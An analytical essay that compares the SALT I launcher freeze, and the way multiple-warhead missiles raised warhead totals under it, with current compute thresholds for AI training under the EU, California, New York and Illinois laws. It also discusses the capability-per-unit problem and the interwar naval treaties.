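# What multiple-warhead missiles under SALT I suggest about limits on AI training compute

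## What a launcher limit and a compute limit count

SALT I, the first round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union, ended in 1972 with a freeze on the number of each side's launchers for long-range nuclear missiles. The freeze did not cover warheads. The United States was already fitting several warheads to a single missile and aiming each warhead at a different target, and the Soviet Union followed. Over the next several years, warhead totals rose steeply while launcher numbers stayed within the agreed limits.

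Training a leading artificial intelligence (AI) model takes an enormous amount of computation, or "compute". Several laws now attach duties to any model whose training uses more than a set amount, and some proposals would forbid training above such an amount. The people who write these rules worry about what the trained model can do, and developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same compute. The missile case is an obvious precedent to examine.

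### Launchers, warheads and MIRV

The engines of a long-range ballistic missile burn for only a few minutes, and then the payload coasts through space and falls towards its target. The payload consists of one or more nuclear warheads, each inside a re-entry vehicle, a cone-shaped shell that protects the warhead from the heat of its fall through the atmosphere. The launcher holds and fires the missile. On land it is a silo, a reinforced shaft with a heavy door, and at sea it is a tube in the hull of a submarine.

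The first long-range missiles carried one warhead each. In 1964 the US Navy deployed the Polaris A-3, which carried three. They separated in flight and fell around a single aim point, so each missile still threatened only one target. But three smaller explosions spread over a city destroy a larger area than one explosion of the same total force, and three warheads are harder to shoot down than one.

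A missile with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRV) can send each warhead to a different target. Its top stage, called the bus, has a guidance system and small engines. After the main engines burn out, the bus adjusts its heading and speed and releases the first re-entry vehicle towards one target. It then changes course slightly and releases the next towards another, and so on until it is empty. Because the bus carries little fuel, the targets must lie within a limited area, though they can be far apart. A force of 1,000 launchers whose missiles carry single warheads, or clusters like those of the Polaris A-3, can strike at most 1,000 targets in one salvo. With three independently aimed warheads on each missile, it can strike 3,000.

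The negotiators of 1972 counted launchers because each side could see the other's launchers. Digging a silo takes months and leaves roads, spoil, concrete and fences that show up in satellite photographs. Submarines take years to build, in yards that both intelligence services knew, and their missile hatches lie in rows along the deck. Warheads are hidden under the missile's nose cone, and the missile is under a closed door, so a satellite photograph looks the same whether the missile carries one warhead or ten. Neither government was ready to let the other's inspectors lift the cone to check.

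### Training runs, chips and FLOP

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. In a training run, computers repeatedly feed the model data, compare its output with the correct answer and adjust the parameters slightly. The first and usually longest stage for a language model is pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next fragment of a text. Post-training follows and includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers or completed tasks. Using the trained model to produce answers is called inference.

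All of this runs on AI chips, processors designed to do huge numbers of simple calculations at once. The usual unit of work is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in a training run. A common rule of thumb for estimating pretraining compute is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of text fragments and then by six. A model with a trillion parameters that trains on 17 trillion fragments therefore needs about 10²⁶ FLOP, a one followed by 26 zeros.

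This total is easily confused with a chip's speed, which engineers state in operations per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled; the chip's rating corresponds to the car's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) uses the example of the A100, an older NVIDIA chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second. In a week it can perform about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. At that rate, 10,000 of these chips would need about a year to perform 10²⁶ operations. Newer chips are much faster, but in real training runs chips operate well below their rated speed.

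There is less agreement about which compute to count than about the unit. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining. They point out that the known statistical relations between compute and performance concern pretraining, and that downstream developers fine-tune the same model many times. They also note that fine-tuning typically took about 1% as much compute as pretraining, with 14% the highest share they knew of for a large model. Those shares are from 2024, before the leading companies began using large amounts of compute for reinforcement learning. Even then, by the estimates they cite, improvements after pretraining could raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Lawmakers have mostly chosen to count post-training as well. The compute thresholds now in law exclude the compute used to serve customers. One answer takes very little, but over the life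 of a popular model the total can be many times the training compute.

### Why regulators count compute

The case for regulating compute starts from scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction error has been observed to fall smoothly as its training compute, data and parameters grow together. Models with lower error are generally more capable, and more capable models can do harm in more ways, whether through misuse or by acting in ways their developers did not intend. Training compute is therefore a rough guide to risk. Developers can easily calculate it from records they already hold, and can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model yet to test. Training runs that use more compute also cost more, so a rule written in FLOP applies mainly to companies that can afford to comply and exempts most universities and small firms.

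Compute also has a physical side that data and algorithms lack. Anyone can copy a dataset or a method for free, but a large training run needs buildings full of chips and a great deal of electricity. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) calls compute detectable for this reason, and also excludable, because governments can restrict who obtains advanced chips. Excluding buyers depends on a concentrated supply. A few companies design the leading chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes most of them, and the Dutch firm ASML builds the lithography machines that its most advanced factories need. Ansari expects this concentration to weaken, and estimates that the time left is of the same order as the years needed to develop and deploy reliable monitoring hardware.

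Heim and Koessler concede that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk. Some models trained with a lot of it are harmless, and some small specialised ones may be dangerous. Ability also does not always rise smoothly with compute. Early versions of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic tests, and scores then jumped at around 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual improvement. That makes little difference to a regulator when the outcome that matters is also all or nothing, such as whether an attack on a computer network works. The researcher Sara Hooker has objected that compute is a poor proxy for risk and that thresholds based on it may soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler answer that a threshold only has to identify the models that deserve a closer look, and that officials should then decide what to require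 using better evidence, such as tests of what the model can do.

Training compute is harder to verify than the physical argument suggests. Heim and Koessler see an advantage in compute because outsiders, such as the cloud companies that rent out the chips, could confirm how much a developer used. Ansari finds no such check in the European Union, the United States or the United Kingdom, where rules that refer to training compute rely on figures that developers report themselves. Nobody yet has a way to confirm a declared number of operations as independently as a satellite could confirm a declared number of silos in 1972.

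### Caps, thresholds and the law in December 2026

Rules can use these numbers as caps or as thresholds. A compute cap forbids training above a set number of operations or holding more than a set number of chips. A compute threshold does not by itself forbid any training, but a developer that exceeds it takes on obligations to the authorities or the public, such as submitting a notification, running a safety test or publishing a plan. The launcher freeze in SALT I was a cap, while the compute rules that governments have enacted for AI training are thresholds.

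| Rule | Threshold (operations) | Main duties above it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶ | Notify the government, share results of safety tests, report on security | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | In force |
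| California SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report critical incidents | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act (signed 2025, amended 2026) | 10²⁶ | Much as in California, plus a disclosure statement | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | 10²⁶ | Much as in New York, plus yearly independent audits | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

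The American order of 2023 was the first of these. It had a threshold for training and another for hardware, which covered computing clusters that had fast internal connections and could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster of that size would reach 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days at full capacity.

The EU's threshold is ten times lower, and the Act presumes that any general-purpose model above it poses a "systemic risk". Under its recitals, developers should add up the compute used for pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The Commission can also change the threshold, though the Act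 contains no formula for doing so.

California's definition, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The law covers a developer that has started a run and intends to pass 10²⁶ operations, so its duties can begin before the model exists. The heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. From 2027, a state agency must advise the legislature each year on whether the definition still fits the technology.

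New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), signed an amended version on 27 March 2026 that closely follows California's law. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, allows 72 hours to report a critical incident, compared with 15 days in California. It also bars large developers from developing or operating a covered model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement mainly covers who owns the company and whom to contact, and it sets no upper limit on the model, although the requirement resembles a licence. Illinois adopted the same 10²⁶ figure in July 2026, according to the American Legal Blogger. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), which compares the three state laws, warns that the federal government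 may challenge some of them.

Few models exceed these thresholds, although the number is growing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates that about 30 publicly available models were above 10²⁵ FLOP in April 2025, and two were above 10²⁶. If spending on compute keeps growing as it had, the paper projects about 165 and 81 by the end of 2028, with wide uncertainty around both figures. Growth in compute pushes more models over a fixed threshold, but better methods let developers build a model of a given ability with fewer operations and so stay below it.

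No law yet caps training compute, though some proposals for international treaties include caps. Chip export rules restrict who may buy the hardware, but not how much anyone may train. The closest thing to a cap before the US Congress is a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a ban on systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and a pause on advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reported in November that developers would then need permits for "advanced" AI, and that the head of the new department could redefine that word as the technology changed.

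The difference between a cap and a threshold matters most when the number goes out of date. Suppose better methods let a developer build, with 10²⁵ operations, a model that used to take 10²⁶. With a threshold at 10²⁶, officials miss a model they would have wanted to examine. They can lower the number or add another test, but they lose some information in the meantime. Under a cap at 10²⁶, the developer has legally built the kind of model the cap was meant to prevent. Heim and Koessler describe gains in efficiency as a field's gradual progress, which they distinguish from deliberate evasion. That distinction is reassuring when the number is only a first filter, but less so when it is a cap, because the model is just as capable whatever its developer intended.

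A limit on launchers restrains the number of targets at risk only while each missile carries about as many independently aimed warheads as it did when negotiators set the limit. A limit on training compute likewise restrains what AI systems can do only while developers get about as much ability from each operation as they did when the limit was set. If warheads per missile or ability per operation rises, the same limit allows more targets at risk or more capable systems.

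## How multiple warheads got round the SALT I launcher freeze

President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country two sites with interceptors for shooting down incoming missiles. The Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for offensive missiles for five years while the two governments worked on a fuller treaty. American officials regarded the freeze as a "holding action".

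### What the Interim Agreement covered

The *Interim Agreement* (1972) barred both sides from starting to build more fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) after 1 July 1972. They could finish the launchers they were already building. They could also add submarine launch tubes, up to a ceiling, if they dismantled an equal number of older launchers.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
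|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers, including those under construction | 1,054 | 1,618 (American estimate) |
| Submarine launchers before any replacement | 656 | 740 |
| Ceiling on submarine launchers | 710 | 950 |
| Ceiling on modern missile submarines | 44 | 62 |

The replacement rule kept each side's total number of launchers the same. If the United States scrapped its 54 old Titan missiles and built 54 more submarine tubes, it would still have 1,710 missile launchers. The Soviet Union could trade 210 older launchers for new tubes and stay at 2,358.

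Article IV allowed both sides to modernise and replace the missiles in these launchers. The agreement did not limit warheads, accuracy or bombers. It also did not cover mobile land-based launchers, although the American delegation declared that deploying them would be inconsistent with the agreement's objectives. The few limits on quality concerned size. Neither side could convert a launcher for light missiles into one for modern heavy missiles, or enlarge a silo by more than 10 to 15 percent. The delegations failed to agree on what made a missile heavy, so the Americans announced their own definition, which did not bind the Soviet Union.

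The negotiators chose not to limit MIRV on offensive missiles, even though they banned it on defensive ones. On the day of the signing, the heads of the two delegations initialled an understanding that the ABM Treaty ruled out any interceptor missile with more than one independently guided warhead. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's official history, *SALT II*, the Soviet Union was allowed more launchers to balance the American lead in warheads, MIRV and accuracy. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, defended the agreement to senators on the same grounds in June 1972. According to Kieninger (2016), *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, he told them that the agreement confined the competition to technology, where the United States was ahead. He was confident that the country would keep its lead in warheads for the life of the agreement even if the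 Soviet Union deployed its own MIRVs.

### MIRV before and after the signing

President Lyndon Johnson authorised the American MIRV programme in January 1965, more than seven years before SALT I was signed. Officials justified it as a cheap way to multiply the force and as a hedge against Soviet missile defences, which a large number of incoming warheads could overwhelm. The two missiles that would carry MIRVs, the Air Force's Minuteman III and the Navy's Poseidon, both made their first flights on 16 August 1968 (Hill Air Force Base, *Aug. 16 marks 50th anniversary of first Minuteman III launch*; Spaceline, *Poseidon Fact Sheet*). Within a week Soviet-led troops had invaded Czechoslovakia, and the arms talks that the American and Soviet governments had been preparing for that autumn did not open until November 1969.

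Meanwhile, by June 1969 the Air Force had carried out seven MIRV test flights with Minuteman missiles and had scheduled 21 more for the following year. According to Kirtland Air Force Base's *April 3, 1970*, the last three development flights began on 3 April 1970, in the same month as the first full round of negotiations. Norris and Cochran's *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces, 1945-1996* (1997) dates the first alert of Minuteman IIIs, at a base in North Dakota, to 19 August 1970. The submarine *James Madison* left on the first patrol with Poseidon missiles on 31 March 1971.

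The Soviet Union was some years behind. Using Soviet archives, Podvig (2008) found in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* that work on its three MIRVed ICBMs, which had four, six and eight warheads, had begun in 1969 and 1970. Flight tests followed in the summer of 1973 and deployment in 1974, and the Soviet Union was soon adding about 500 ICBM warheads a year. The American arms control agency had predicted in 1969 that Soviet heavy missiles could carry eight warheads each by 1978, but the first eight-warhead missiles entered service in 1974.

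When Nixon and Brezhnev signed SALT I, the United States had MIRVed missiles in its silos and submarines. The Soviet Union was still developing its own, and American intelligence had seen early signs of that programme three years earlier.

### Warhead totals under the freeze

By July 1975 the Air Force had installed 550 Minuteman IIIs with up to three warheads each, or up to 1,650 in all. The other 504 American silos held 450 Minuteman IIs and 54 Titans. These had one warhead each, except for ten Minuteman IIs that instead carried a radio transmitter to send launch orders in a nuclear war. Those 494 warheads bring the total to as many as 2,144. Before the Air Force introduced multiple warheads, the same 1,054 silos held 1,044.

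The increase at sea was larger. The Navy put Poseidon on 31 submarines with 16 tubes each, 496 missiles in all. At ten warheads per missile they carried 4,960, the total in Nuclear Companion's *Poseidon C-3 Missile*. Ten is the upper figure, and Norris and Cochran, citing Senate testimony, think the average load was probably nine until the Navy withdrew its last older submarines, for a total of 4,464. Those older submarines carried another 160 Polaris missiles, whose clustered warheads count as one per missile. If each Poseidon carried ten, the 656 American submarine tubes went from 656 independently aimed warheads to 5,120. The whole American missile force had 1,700 warheads on 1,710 launchers in 1969 and 7,264 on the same number of launchers in 1978.

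The totals below come mainly from two editions of the tables that Norris and Cochran compiled for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. The American figures are from the earlier edition, *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces, 1946-1989*, and the Soviet warhead figures are from the 1997 revision. The launcher totals include bombers, which the freeze did not cover. The last two Soviet launcher totals are approximate.

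| End of year | US launchers | US warheads | Soviet launchers | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 2,100 | 5,239 | 1,835 | 2,327 |
| 1975 | 2,106 | 10,090 | 2,515 | 3,565 |
| 1980 | 2,022 | 10,608 | about 2,550 | 7,488 |
| 1985 | 1,965 | 11,974 | about 2,500 | 9,997 |

Soviet launcher numbers still rose in the early 1970s because the agreement let the Soviet Union finish silos and submarines it was already building before the freeze. Most of the growth in Soviet warheads came later, when launcher numbers had levelled off. American warhead numbers rose earlier and faster, and bombers account for little of the increase. Warheads on American missiles alone rose from 1,900 to 6,112 between 1970 and 1975. Growth then slowed sharply because most of the missiles due to receive MIRVs already had them.

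All these figures are estimates. The Pentagon published lower ones at the time, of about 4,000 American and 1,800 Soviet warheads at the end of 1970, and 9,200 and 6,000 at the start of 1980. The American figures differ largely because analysts assign different numbers of bombs to each bomber. For the Soviet figures, Norris and Cochran assumed that every MIRVed ICBM carried a full load, though they thought this unlikely. In both sets of estimates, the American total at least doubled during the 1970s and the Soviet total more than tripled.

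Kissinger's forecast held for the five years it covered. At the end of 1977, the year the Interim Agreement expired, the United States still had more than twice as many strategic warheads as the Soviet Union. But the Soviet Union kept a larger share of its force on land, and its ICBMs were bigger and could lift more. Podvig found that by 1978–79 it had almost 500 ICBMs with MIRVs, which alone carried more than 3,000 warheads, compared with 2,144 on all American ICBMs.

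This alarmed American planners because MIRVs favour the side that attacks silos first. One missile with ten accurate warheads might destroy several enemy missiles in the ground, each of which may also carry several warheads, so the side that fires first can destroy more weapons than it uses. In the late 1970s, many in Washington assumed that the Soviet Union could destroy about 90 percent of American ICBMs by firing only 210 of its own. With ten warheads each, 210 missiles carry 2,100, enough to aim two at nearly every American silo. Leitenberg (1985), in *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities*, agreed that the United States had lost much of its advantage in this kind of attack since the mid-1970s, and attributed this to Soviet MIRVs and stronger Soviet silos. But he thought that most published estimates of American losses were greatly exaggerated.

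Podvig's archival figures support him. American intelligence estimated that half the warheads on the improved Soviet missiles of the late 1970s would land within 220 to 280 metres of their targets. Soviet planners used a figure of 350 to 400 metres, based on their own flight tests. Podvig calculates that in 1991 the Soviet force barely matched the ability to destroy silos that American intelligence had attributed to it a decade earlier. The number of warheads had risen as fast as the Americans feared, but the warheads were less able to destroy silos than their number suggested.

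### Whether the freeze caused the growth

Gerard Smith, who ran the American arms control agency and led the delegation to the talks, warned Nixon's advisers in 1969 that if an agreement leaves some weapon systems open, "you divert the arms race into the permitted channels". Kieninger argues that SALT I "spurred the arms race" and forced the Nixon administration to put more resources into strategic weapons. Historians at the U.S. Department of Defense similarly wrote that SALT as a whole "exacerbated" the arms race, because it left MIRV unlimited and expressly permitted modernisation.

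The freeze does not seem to have turned American effort towards MIRV, which would almost certainly have gone ahead in the United States without SALT I. The United States had stopped at 1,054 silos and 656 submarine tubes in 1967, five years before any agreement required it to. By the end of 1971, MIRV had already added about 1,400 warheads to its missiles. Time's *Busload of Megatons*, written before the new missiles entered service, reports a plan for 500 Minuteman IIIs with MIRVs, only slightly fewer than the 550 the Air Force ended up with.

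The diversion argument is more plausible for the Soviet Union. Soviet factories were producing 200 to 300 new missiles a year during the talks, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016), by the arms control analyst Michael Krepon. Once the government could no longer dig new silos, it had a reason to get more out of the ones it had, and it may well have shifted some of the money to MIRVs. Yet work on the three Soviet MIRV designs was already under way two or three years before the signing. Podvig traces the decision to deploy them to a dispute within the Soviet leadership, so bitter that it became known as the "small civil war", over whether to keep the vulnerable missiles of the 1960s or build new ones in hardened silos that could survive an attack and retaliate. The leadership chose hardened silos and filled many of them with MIRVed missiles.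 The freeze did not start that programme, though it may have affected its speed and scale.

MIRV was originally meant to defeat a nationwide Soviet missile defence. The ABM Treaty ended the prospect of such a defence, but neither country slowed its MIRV programme. Krepon concludes that Washington pursued MIRV mainly because of the Soviet missile build-up and because it wanted to be able to destroy Soviet weapons in their silos. Cost also mattered. Melvin Laird, then Nixon's defence secretary, later recalled MIRV as a relatively cheap way to strengthen the force when many members of Congress were hostile to defence spending.

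Kieninger's documents are most persuasive in showing that MIRV shaped the freeze. In October 1969 Nixon told Kissinger that MIRV was the only issue on which "we really want to hold the line". Congress was pressing for a ban, so in April 1970 the White House offered one, but attached a demand for on-site inspections that it expected the Soviet Union to refuse. In May 1971 John McCloy, who chaired the president's outside advisory committee on arms control, warned Nixon that simple ceilings on missile numbers would open a new competition in MIRVs. A year later Nixon signed simple ceilings on launcher numbers. The United States had already stopped building launchers, and it had kept the MIRVs it was building out of the agreement.

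It is unclear whether a broader agreement was possible. In 1969 Smith had proposed that both sides stop where they were, with no new launchers, no MIRVs and no missile defences. Nixon forbade him to put this to the Soviet delegation, so nobody knows how it would have replied. William Hyland, one of Kissinger's closest aides, later described the refusal to ban MIRVs as the key decision in the history of SALT I, but he doubted that Nixon and Kissinger could have got both a ban and tight limits on missile defence past the Pentagon and then persuaded Moscow to accept them. Kissinger told reporters in 1974 that he wished he had thought through "the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully" in 1969 and 1970. Krepon considers this less than candid, since everyone involved in the decision knew that warhead numbers would rise.

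American officials defended the freeze in *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972). The Soviet Union was building eight or nine missile submarines a year and could have had 80 to 85 modern ones within five years, with more than 1,000 missiles. The agreement held it to 62 submarines and 950 missiles. The United States gave up very little, because it had no new submarine that it could launch before 1978 or 1979. The officials conceded that the Soviet Union might not have meant to build more ICBMs anyway, which makes the benefit on land hard to measure. Still, MIRV made a launcher ceiling more valuable in one respect, because every hundred extra silos holding the Soviet six-warhead missile would have meant 600 more warheads. Doty (1975) argued in *Strategic Arms Limitation After SALT I* that the ABM Treaty brought a further gain by helping to introduce the two powers to restraint that each could verify.

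### From launchers to warheads

Once the United States had its own MIRVs in place, it had little left to trade for Soviet restraint. In May 1973 Kissinger asked Brezhnev to accept a freeze that would have kept MIRVs off Soviet land-based missiles while the Americans kept theirs, and Brezhnev flatly refused. That summer Kissinger privately called the American position "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward".

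The two sides first agreed on a numerical limit for MIRVs in November 1974, when President Gerald Ford met Brezhnev in Vladivostok. They settled on 2,400 missile launchers and bombers each, of which no more than 1,320 could have MIRVs. This sublimit still counted missiles rather than warheads, so a missile with three warheads used up as much of the allowance as one with ten. It was also high enough for the United States to complete its whole programme of 550 Minuteman IIIs and 496 Poseidons, 1,046 missiles in all, with room for 274 more. Doty observed that the ceilings allowed both sides to go on with most of the weapons they were planning and would constrain them only after that.

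The Vladivostok outline did not become a treaty until June 1979. SALT II lowered the ceiling for missiles with MIRVs to 1,200 and limited how many warheads each type could carry, based on what its owner had tested. The US Senate never approved the treaty, but the United States kept to its limits for some years. In 1985 the Navy took a Poseidon submarine out of service to stay under the MIRV ceiling. At the end of that year the United States had 1,198 missiles with MIRVs and nearly 12,000 strategic warheads.

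No treaty limited the number of warheads until START I, which Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in July 1991. It allowed each side 6,000 warheads under agreed counting rules, on no more than 1,600 missiles and bombers. This was nineteen years after the launcher freeze and almost twenty-one after the first Minuteman III went on alert. The Soviet total had peaked in 1989 at about 11,500 warheads, five times the 1970 figure. So that each side could check the new limit, the Soviet Union accepted on-site inspections, which it had rejected as too intrusive during the first talks. Each side's inspectors could now visit the other's missile bases and count the re-entry vehicles on a missile.

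## Growth per counted unit, and how other arms limits fared

START I counted warheads, so it covered the growth that MIRVs had allowed under SALT I's launcher freeze. But a warhead can also get better at destroying its target, and a warhead count doesn't measure that. The same problem can arise with any unit a treaty counts.

### Number of units and capability per unit

Call the number of counted units N and the capability of each unit q. Total capability C is then

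C = N × q

Under SALT I, N was the number of launchers, q was the number of independently aimed warheads on each, and C was the number of targets a side could strike at once. A cap on N caps C only while q stays the same. If q doubles, C doubles too, without anyone breaking the agreement.

A cap on N still slows growth. A country that adds 10% more units a year and makes each unit 20% more capable increases its total capability by 32% a year. If it has to stop adding units, growth falls to 20%. To stop growth altogether, the parties would have to halve N each time q doubles.

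MIRV was close to a one-off jump in q. It roughly quadrupled the average number of warheads per American missile launcher, but left little more to gain because a missile can lift only so much weight. After a jump like this, the cap binds again, though at a higher level than its negotiators may have had in mind.

Steady growth in q gradually weakens a cap. At 25% a year, q triples in five years, grows ninefold in ten and reaches 87 times its starting value in twenty. An official who knows only that capability has tripled by the fifth year cannot tell whether the increase is over or has barely begun. The official also needs to know what is driving q and whether it has a physical limit.

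### Cheating, substitution and borderline designs

Capability can also rise under a cap for reasons unrelated to q. A party may cheat by holding more units than it declares. The remedy for that is better inspection. A party may also shift its effort to a class of weapon that the agreement does not count, as SALT I allowed with bombers. The parties can address that by widening the agreement.

A borderline design keeps a weapon just outside a legal definition. Before the First World War, European governments had outlawed poison gas only in projectiles. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, point out that Germany's first large chlorine attack, at Ypres in 1915, was technically permissible because the gas came from canisters. To prevent such designs, the parties need a better definition.

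None of these remedies works against growth in q. Perfect inspection of every silo and submarine in 1975 would have confirmed that launcher numbers were within the limits. Governments understood the difficulty at the time. Gelber (1974) wrote in *Technical Innovation and Arms Control* that each superpower had to hedge against the chance that the other would "design around" any set of limits, and that agreeing to restrain quality was one of the main difficulties in extending SALT I.

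### More destructive power from the same number of warheads

A missile force can become much more dangerous to silos without gaining more warheads. A warhead destroys a silo if it explodes close enough for the blast to crush it. The blast's energy spreads through a volume, so the distance at which it can crush a silo grows with the cube root of the energy released, called the yield, Y. The area within that distance grows with the square of the distance, and so with Y^(2/3).

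The other factor is accuracy. Its usual measure is the circular error probable, or CEP, which Kristensen, McKinzie and Postol (2017), in *How US nuclear force modernization is undermining strategic stability*, define as the radius of a circle around the aim point within which half the warheads should land. The area over which shots scatter grows with the square of the CEP. Dividing the first area by the second gives a standard measure of a warhead's ability to destroy hardened targets, called lethality or K:

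K = Y^(2/3) / CEP²

Halving the miss distance (CEP) divides the bottom of this fraction by four, so K quadruples. Getting the same gain from a bigger explosion takes eight times the yield, because Y^(2/3) has to quadruple and 4^(3/2) is eight.

Lethality also adds up across warheads. Let r be the distance within which an explosion destroys the silo. If shots scatter around the aim point in a bell curve, equally in all directions, one warhead has a chance of 1 − 0.5^((r/CEP)²) of destroying it. The exponent is proportional to K, and the exponents of separate shots add. C = N × q therefore fits attacks on a silo closely, because four warheads with a K of 1 have the same chance of destroying it as one warhead with a K of 4. The table starts from a warhead whose r equals its CEP, and assumes that every missile works and that the shots do not interfere with one another.

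| Attack on one silo | Total lethality | Chance of destroying it |
|---|---|---|
| One original warhead | 1 | 50% |
| One warhead with twice the yield | 1.6 | 67% |
| One warhead with eight times the yield | 4 | 94% |
| One warhead with half the CEP | 4 | 94% |
| Four original warheads | 4 | 94% |
| Eight warheads, each with an eighth of the yield | 2 | 75% |

The last row shows another advantage of MIRV. Dividing the same explosive power among eight warheads doubles total lethality even when all eight are aimed at the same silo, although in practice the bus and the extra re-entry vehicles use up part of the payload.

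The formula also explains why it mattered so much that American intelligence overestimated Soviet accuracy in the late 1970s. Soviet planners used a CEP about 1.5 times the American estimate. The square of 1.5 is 2.25, so each Soviet warhead had less than half the lethality that the Americans had estimated.

The United States also raised q in this way. From 1979 the Air Force replaced the roughly 170-kiloton warheads on 300 of its Minuteman IIIs with warheads of about 335 kilotons. The missiles still carried up to three each. The higher yield alone made each warhead 57% more lethal, and improvements to the guidance software added to that. The change would not have shown up in a count of launchers or warheads.

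### Quantitative and qualitative arms races

The American political scientist Samuel Huntington described this kind of growth well before the superpowers signed their first arms treaties. In *Arms Races*, Huntington (1958) wrote that states expand their existing forces in a quantitative arms race, and replace them with new and more effective ones in a qualitative race. He expected an agreement on numbers to "channel competition into qualitative areas". Huntington meant this as a recommendation, but eleven years later Gerard Smith gave Nixon's advisers much the same forecast as a warning.

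He thought quantitative races were more likely to end in war than qualitative ones. The state with more money and determination takes a lasting lead, and both populations bear rising costs until war may seem preferable to continuing the race. He compared a qualitative race to a series of hundred-yard dashes, each from a fresh starting line. Rivals tend to arrive at the same inventions at about the same time, so a lead in quality rarely lasts. New weapons also tend to replace old ones instead of adding to total spending. British naval spending fell from £12.8 million in 1859 to less than £11 million in 1867, while ironclads were replacing wooden ships.

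His best example of a fresh start is HMS *Dreadnought*, the British battleship of 1906 whose uniform battery of heavy guns made earlier battleships obsolete. Britain had 63 battleships of the older kind and Germany had 26. By 1908 Britain had authorised twelve of the new kind and Germany nine. A 1905 treaty fixing the ratio of battleships would have protected a British advantage that was about to lose most of its value.

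The Soviet Union deployed MIRVs about four years after the United States, which fits Huntington's point that a lead in quality rarely lasts. His view that competition in quality is safer fits less well, because accurate MIRVs gave an advantage to whoever fired first. His comparison of costs and resources leaves out that danger. When the Federation of American Scientists reprinted the essay in 1987, its editors remarked that MIRVs had made America's own land-based missiles obsolete once the Soviet Union also had MIRVs.

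Whether a change counts as quantity or quality also depends on the unit. MIRV improved the quality of each launcher but increased the quantity of warheads. Negotiators can therefore turn some growth in q into growth in N by counting something closer to what they care about. They did this in START I by counting warheads, which left the lethality of each warhead as the new q.

Other writers have wanted to move away from counting. Bertram's (1978) paper on technological change, *The future of arms control, pt.II*, proposes restricting military missions, the tasks that forces can carry out, rather than particular weapons. Peczeli (2024) argues for a shift from quantitative to qualitative arms control in emerging technologies, with guardrails that would let competition continue while reducing the risk of unintended conflict. Both approaches make agreements less dependent on a fixed unit, but limits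 on missions are harder to verify than limits on silos.

### The Washington and London naval treaties

Almost every kind of escape from limits appeared under the naval treaties between the world wars. The Washington treaty of 1922 limited the total tonnage of capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers, to 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. Aircraft carriers had separate, much lower limits.

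The limits on capital ships held up well. The five countries had also agreed to build almost no new ones for ten years, and the London Treaty of 1930 extended this pause, with exceptions for France and Italy, to the end of 1936. Navies improved their battle fleets mainly by building new ships, so the pause slowed the growth of q as well as N. They could still modernise old ships, and Japan gave some battlecruisers new engines that raised their speed to about 30 knots. But they could not routinely replace an old hull with a better one of the same tonnage, whereas SALT I expressly let both sides replace old missiles with better ones.

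Naval competition moved to cruisers, the next size down. The Washington treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, but it limited each one to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, partly because Britain already had some ships nearly that large. All five navies were soon building cruisers up to those limits. Huntington counts this as a ten-year arms race between Britain and the United States, which ended only when the London Treaty limited cruiser fleets. That treaty allowed the Americans 18 heavy cruisers, the British 15 and the Japanese 12, and set a separate tonnage limit for light cruisers.

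Navies also designed ships right up to the new boundary. A cruiser counted as heavy if its guns were larger than 6.1 inches, so Japan designed the *Mogami* class with fifteen guns of exactly that size on each ship. The US Navy responded with the *Brooklyn* class, which had fifteen 6-inch guns per ship. After the treaties lapsed, Japan replaced the guns on each of its four *Mogami* ships with ten 8-inch guns, which made them heavy cruisers.

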